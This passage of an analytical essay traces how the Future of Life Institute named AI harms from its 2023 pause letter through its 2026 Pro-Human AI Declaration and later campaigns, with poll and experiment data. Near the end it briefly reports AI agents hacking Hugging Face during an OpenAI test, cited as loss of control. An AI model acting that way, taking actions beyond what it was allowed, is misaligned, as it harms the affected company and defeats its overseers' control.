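When the six months were up, Tegmark told Albergotti that he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause." He said that people had been anxious about AI but afraid to say so in case others called them "Luddite scaremongers". His "key goal" was to make them feel safe discussing whether to continue at full speed or slow some things down.

In another interview that month, in AIPressRoom's *Six months on from the “pause” letter*, he specified that the anxiety people couldn't voice was about existential risk. He said he had wanted to move the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can express without seeming extreme. Jaan Tallinn, an FLI co-founder, similarly said in the September press release that he had supported the letter to make AI experts' growing fears known and "to see how people responded".

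All of these statements came after the laboratories had ignored the letter, when it was convenient to have had a goal that did not depend on their cooperation. In March, FLI presented the pause as a practical measure. According to Akhil, it would provide time to design new institutions, monitor hardware, learn how to audit advanced systems and set safety standards.

But Tegmark probably had low expectations before September. The same newsletter recalls the physicists who in 1945 urged the United States not to use the atomic bomb on Japan, then asks how likely AI laboratories are to pause their research despite commercial and geopolitical pressure. According to *Summary*, Tegmark told Fridman in the interview released that April that enough public pressure could slow the race. In another FLI newsletter that spring, Will Jones listed "AI safety goes mainstream" among the letter's effects. FLI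 clearly cared about the public debate within weeks of publishing the letter. The claim that the debate mattered more than the pause seems to have first appeared in September.

Even if we accept that claim, it explains only why the letter included the questions about nonhuman minds and loss of control. In 2023 people could worry openly about propaganda or jobs without seeming strange. Perhaps including these familiar worries made people more willing to sign a letter that also raised stranger ones. Vardi, for example, would have been unlikely to sign a letter about nonhuman minds alone. Tegmark did not make this argument in either interview.

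The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, had almost the same purpose. Its introduction says that people can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that the statement is meant to "open up discussion". The Center did this with one sentence about extinction, so opening up discussion did not require a list of different harms.

Tegmark came closer to defending the mixture when the second interviewer asked about critics who said talk of existential risk distracts from current harms. He said he had "zero criticism" of people who focused on current harms, and that fighting between the two groups only helped "Big Tech divide and conquer" those who wanted to rein it in. He also told Albergotti that there would be many "lesser disasters" before any threat of extinction. He said liability and oversight aimed at those disasters would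 encourage a culture of safety, slow development and leave more time to prepare for the larger dangers.

That gives people who fear extinction a good reason to support measures against smaller harms, and it fits the letter's list of remedies. But Tegmark was talking about alliances and policy six months after the letter, and he did not say that FLI had chosen its four questions with this in mind.

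In September, the prominent signatories still disagreed about the main danger. In statements the institute published with its press release, Harari compared AI to an approaching fleet of aliens and warned that we might lose control of the planet. The psychologist Gary Marcus complained that nobody had stopped language models from making things up and that companies would not disclose their training data. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak wanted a policy framework that "holds human beings responsible" for what AI does.

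### Whether one fear crowds out another

The letter gave several reasons for a pause, but it could still become known for the most frightening one. Struckman and Kupiec, who were sympathetic to FLI, described it as a warning about existential risk, although that phrase does not appear in its body. A shorter version of their study in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, also introduced the letter as "concerned by the existential risks of AI". They had read the letter closely and found signatories with many other worries, so casual readers were probably even more likely to remember it as a warning about existential risk.

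Critics thought this did real damage. The AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and Several Other Technologists Call for a Pause on Training* quotes Sarah Myers West, managing director of a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, as saying that by focusing on hypothetical and long-term risks, the letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023) argued that images of all-powerful machines encourage investment in technology firms and weaken the case for regulating them.

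The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) later tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

They split participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated statements about AI's risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause an outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

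The table shows how the existential headlines shifted the ratings. The numbers in brackets are p-values, adjusted because testing many hypotheses makes chance results more likely. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| Rating | Scale | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | Not reported | +0.25 (0.01) |
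| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | Not reported | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | Not reported | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | Not reported | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, the other three rows should show decreases. Only one figure fell, the perceived impact of immediate harms in May, but that drop was just short of statistical significance and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

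The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They are less informative about the pause letter, because no group read a text that mixed the two kinds of risk, and months of news coverage may affect people differently from a few headlines. They also did not test what happens in newsrooms and parliaments, where time is limited. Myers West was talking about regulation and enforcement, which could suffer even if public opinion stayed the same. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, likewise counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

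There is also a practical argument for including everyday harms, whether or not extreme ones distract from them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications organisations, found that campaigns centred on existential risk had not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rose more readily when campaigners talked about jobs, relationships and mental health. The pause letter includes a question about jobs but none about relationships or mental health, although Rojas and Baeza-Yates had both worried about what chatbots could do to people who confide in them.

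## How FLI sought broader support afterwards (2023 to 2026)

In October 2023, FLI addressed the dispute between people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its future ones. With Encode Justice, a youth movement of nearly 900 people, it wrote an open letter to eight members of the US Congress titled *AI Licensing for a Better Future: On Addressing Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats*. FLI's list of open letters gives the date as 25 October.

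FLI and Encode Justice began with the present harms of algorithmic bias, disinformation, democratic erosion and lost jobs, then turned to larger risks, such as AI that helps people make bombs or chemical weapons, and systems that humans "may struggle to control". They argued that lawmakers did not have to choose between them, because AI governance is "not zero-sum" and rules made now could limit both kinds of harm.

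They asked for a federal licensing system, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Independent evaluators would test for discrimination, manipulation and loss of control, and developers would have to show that an advanced system was fair and safe before deploying it. Licensing suits people with different worries better than a pause does, because a regulator can refuse a licence over either discrimination or loss of control. But the regulator would still have to divide its time between the two, so licensing doesn't remove the competition for attention that critics of the pause letter complained about.

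Anthony Aguirre changed the list of risks again on the letter's first anniversary. In *The Pause Letter: One year later*, Aguirre (2024) listed the risks behind the letter as misinformation and digital impersonation, automation that condemns millions to "economic disempowerment", terrorists with biological and chemical weapons, and extreme concentration of power, "and many more". The first two match the letter's questions about propaganda and jobs. The other two replace its questions about nonhuman minds and loss of control of civilisation, although Aguirre did call the race "out-of-control" and the systems "uncontrollable". He gave no reason for the change. A reader who knew only his article would have thought the pause letter much less strange than its critics did.

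He also stopped appealing to the laboratories. He wrote that they had shown their main commitment was to speed, so lawmakers would have to impose safety on them.

### Short statements

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety had already tried a very different form, a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives one reason for concern and asks for no particular policy. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Meyer (2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*) that longer statements can lose their core message and that "people might object to small details".

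Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who headed leading laboratories, signed the Center's statement, though neither had signed the pause letter. Meyer thought the lack of detail helped attract such executives, because the statement made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do. He also noted that it left out propaganda and bias.

FLI's Statement on Superintelligence is almost as short, at 30 words, but it calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". FLI released it on 22 October 2025, according to the institute's newsletter that month, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, but FLI's list of open letters gives 22 September and its press release is now dated 27 March 2026.

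The statement that people endorsed contains no reasons. FLI kept its mixture of worries but moved it to a preamble, which CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* quoted. The list begins with people losing their economic value and power, continues with threats to liberty, dignity, human control and national security, and ends with "even potential human extinction".

The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, and Prince Harry. FLI reported almost 65,000 signatures in its newsletter within the month, and its list showed 134,015 by June 2026. A CBS News reporter interpreted the inclusion of Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's movement. FLI clearly enjoyed the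 effect, and asked in its newsletter who would have predicted that Bannon and Rice would sign the same letter.

Tegmark told the Financial Times, "What unites us is our humanity," according to the English version in Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. He added that more and more people thought the greatest threat might come from machines rather than other companies or countries. He told CBS News that earlier arguments had been "the nerds versus the nerds" and that criticism of AI had now gone mainstream.

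The signatories' own comments, which FLI published in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, are less uniform. Stuart Russell wrote about the chance of human extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that would "groom our kids" and "turn us all into slop junkies", which existing chatbots and video generators could do. Prohibiting superintelligence would not fully address his concern, just as the pause would not have fully addressed worries about propaganda. Russell denied that the statement was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", although its text asks for a prohibition.

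In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* (2025), Tegmark gave another purpose for the 2025 statement. He divided people who work on AI safety into those who want their own company or country to build superintelligence first, but safely, and those who want nobody to race. People from both camps had signed the extinction statement. He wrote that the 2025 statement "conveniently separates the two groups" and that a key goal was to make the public aware of the difference. He had invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign, and none did. FLI was therefore seeking a wider range of political allies while distinguishing itself more clearly from the AI companies.

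In the same post, Tegmark explained why the statement doesn't define its terms as a law would. FLI wanted to leave detailed wording until there was enough political will for a ban, much as legislators had agreed that they needed laws against child pornography before settling the definitions in them. His explanation doesn't cover how FLI chose the harms in the preamble.

FLI also used polling to show that the public agreed. In a survey it released with the statement, 64 per cent of Americans said that superintelligence should never be developed, or not until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported unregulated development. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* (Transformer's publisher receives money from FLI) divides the 64 per cent into 30 who wanted superhuman AI never to exist and 34 who wanted proof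 of safety first. Tegmark went further in the press release, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently counted everybody who had not chosen unregulated development, but not choosing that option is a much weaker position than opposing a race.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI brought the allies together before asking them to sign its next text. In *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, a report for The Verge, Nguyen (2026) says about 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel. They included church leaders, trade unionists, progressive organisers and conservative commentators, and nobody knew who else was coming until they entered the room. Nguyen places the meeting in early January, but FLI's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) carries the dates 26 to 28 January.

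FLI released the declaration on 4 March. Its 33 principles fall under five themes: human control of AI, concentrated power, the "human experience" (including childhood and family life), personal liberty, and the accountability of AI companies. (*Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (Dawn, 2026) gives 34, but the text and FLI's press release both have 33.) Different groups can easily find their own concerns in it. It includes principles against AI that supplants family, friendship and faith communities, against chatbots that exploit children's attachment, against monopolies and government bailouts, and against legal personhood for AI. It also calls for criminal penalties for some executives and repeats the demand to prohibit superintelligence, with the same two conditions.

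*"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Bannon, Rice, Bengio and Russell also endorsed this text, as did Moshe Vardi, the computer scientist who had signed the pause letter while disagreeing with almost every line.

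FLI says the declaration was written quite differently from the 2023 pause letter, which its staff wrote and most signatories first saw when FLI asked them to sign. According to Hardin, the coalition wrote the declaration in several in-person workshops, met in New Orleans to ratify it, and finalised it afterwards. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Nguyen that she had helped draft it, although she missed the meeting. Joe Allen of the advocacy group Humans First described an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan. At least 94 per cent of attendees approved each position in the declaration.

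Participants helped shape the text, but it is hard to say how much. FLI invited them and wrote the preamble, which warns of a "race to replace" people. The principle on superintelligence follows FLI's statement of the previous October almost word for word. Without the drafts, nobody outside the process can tell which principles the unions or churches proposed, or what they persuaded FLI to change. The high approval could mean that participants negotiated well, or that FLI's draft already suited the people it invited. Allen said the group quickly agreed that lethal weapons should not be under AI control alone, but the declaration has no separate principle about them, only a ban on systems designed to control weapons of mass destruction and general rules on human control.

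Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures Program, told Nguyen that excluding the AI industry was "a very deliberate design choice", because companies' size and money tended to let their views dominate such events. In 2017, by contrast, Altman, Musk and Hassabis had endorsed the Asilomar principles.

Weingarten gave a practical reason for seeking broad support. Her union could press lawmakers on child safety by itself, but lawmakers would be more nervous if other unions, religious organisations and people from the opposing party joined in. Javorsky kept hearing participants say that they would not "have the luxury" of debating their other disagreements if they got AI wrong. Tegmark, now FLI's chair, told Dawn that this was the first clear alternative path to win the support of such a broad coalition.

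A long list gives each group more to like, but also more to object to. If each of the 33 principles had 94 per cent support and people's objections were independent, only about 13 per cent (0.94³³) would accept the whole list. The true share was probably much higher, since 94 per cent was the lowest score and the same few people may have objected repeatedly. Still, the greater scope for objections helps to explain why the line above the principles describes signatories as agreeing "with the spirit" of them. FLI had made a similar allowance for the pause letter, but in an FAQ nine days after the letter's date.

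This time FLI also published at least one supporter's reservation. In the supporter list in FLI's *New Poll* (2026), the Project Liberty Institute strongly supports the declaration's vision but says some provisions on liability and competition need more work.

### The harms FLI named over time

The table compares the harms named in the pause letter with those named in FLI's later texts. The entries for the superintelligence statement come from its preamble.

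| Harm | Pause letter, 2023 | Joint letter, 2023 | Aguirre, 2024 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or synthetic content | Propaganda and untruth | Disinformation | Misinformation, impersonation | Absent | Unlabelled AI content |
| Work | Automation of all jobs | Labour displacement | Mass automation | Economic obsolescence | Replacement in most jobs |
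| Bias | Absent | Algorithmic bias | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Weapons | Absent | Bombs, chemical weapons | Biological and chemical weapons | Only "national security risks" | AI control of weapons of mass destruction |
| Concentrated power | Only "unelected tech leaders" | Absent | Power in a few hands | Absent | Monopolies, unaccountable institutions |
| Civil liberties | Absent | Named | Absent | Named | Named, with privacy |
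| Children and relationships | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Emotional attachment, stunted growth, weaker families |
| Loss of control | Of civilisation | Of AI beyond human ability | "Uncontrollable" systems | Named | Named |
| Replacement or extinction | Minds that replace us | "Potentially existential consequences" | Absent | Extinction | Replacement of humanity |

Bias is mentioned only in the letter that FLI wrote with Encode Justice, and children are mentioned only in the declaration, which FLI produced with unions, parents' groups and churches. This suggests that partners influenced the choice of harms, and the news probably did too. By autumn 2025, for example, California had passed a chatbot law that requires better safeguards against suicide and extra protection for minors.

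The declaration's 33 principles strikingly leave out bias, which the pause letter's critics cared about so much. Perhaps the subject was too divisive for a coalition that included Bannon, but that is a guess. The declaration also leaves out the word "extinction", which was in the preamble of the superintelligence statement five months earlier.

### Objections to broad coalitions

A common complaint is that people can agree on a short text because it leaves out the difficult parts. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the policy writer Dean Ball made this complaint about the superintelligence statement, pointing out that FLI had not explained how a moratorium would work or how hard it would be to carry out. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. That is plausible and matches Tegmark's defence,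 but a statement that leaves the details for later is a poor guide to whether its signatories would support any particular law.

By July 2026 Ball was working at OpenAI, and he signed a letter intended to fill the gap. In the letter, which FLI did not organise, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked for the ability to slow down later rather than an immediate slowdown, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

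Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praised the letter for being on the "Pareto frontier" of what a letter can say and who will sign it, meaning that its writers could not have said more without losing signatures. He thought it helped that they avoided the word "pause" and did not spell out the threats to human existence.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff have long warned about human extinction, objected that the phrase "emerging risks" let ordinary readers think of security breaches while signatories meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz answered that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and that this was right. His defence works if the aim is only to prepare for a decision, but it is weaker when lawmakers need to know how much danger justifies acting, because ambiguous wording hides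 the signatories' disagreement on that point.

The same objection applies to FLI's polling on the declaration. In February 2026 FLI asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between two visions of AI. 80 per cent preferred the one that combined human control, limits on concentrated power, protection for children, privacy and corporate accountability, and only 10 per cent chose fast progress with few rules. A voter who cared only about protecting children could have picked the first vision, so the 80 per cent figure does not show support for the whole package. But FLI also asked about principles separately, and 69 per cent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until its two conditions hold, while 9 per cent disagreed. Among Trump voters, 73 per cent chose the first vision, which is good evidence that the coalition's range of views exists beyond the people who gathered at the hotel in New Orleans.

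Public agreement doesn't guarantee political success. Alan Minsky, who leads the Progressive Democrats of America, told Nguyen that he could not foresee opposition to the declaration from the left or the right. Yet Dawn reported that leading figures in Silicon Valley and the White House already dismissed FLI's work as "AI doomerism" that would hand the AI race to China.

### The campaigns in late 2026

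FLI has since funded and organised work under the label "pro-human". Its advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, had a budget of up to $8 million and began in five American states. Aguirre, now FLI's president and chief executive, co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations, and FLI held a one-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The campaign group Ekō is collecting public signatures for the declaration and aims to reach one million. Its 2026 appeal adds surveillance and rising energy bills to the reasons for signing.

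FLI's demands have become more specific again. In *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, issued during the UN General Assembly in September, Aguirre (2026) asked every country to require licensing, hold companies liable, make executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and halt the most dangerous capabilities. He singled out recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Companies that could not meet basic safety requirements would lose access to the market.

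This statement described loss of control as a present problem as well as a future risk. That summer, AI agents had hacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, and Aguirre wrote that companies "have already lost control of their products". The same week, twenty-two countries declared that AI must stay under human control, but President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

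After the US midterm elections in November, FLI's head of US policy said in *Statement: The pro-human movement is winning* that voters in Republican and Democratic states had embraced candidates who wanted to regulate AI (Kleinman, 2026). He named no candidates or results, so his statement is weak evidence that AI decided any race. The complaints he listed against AI companies were that they made companions for children and replacements for workers, and built data centres in communities that did not want them.
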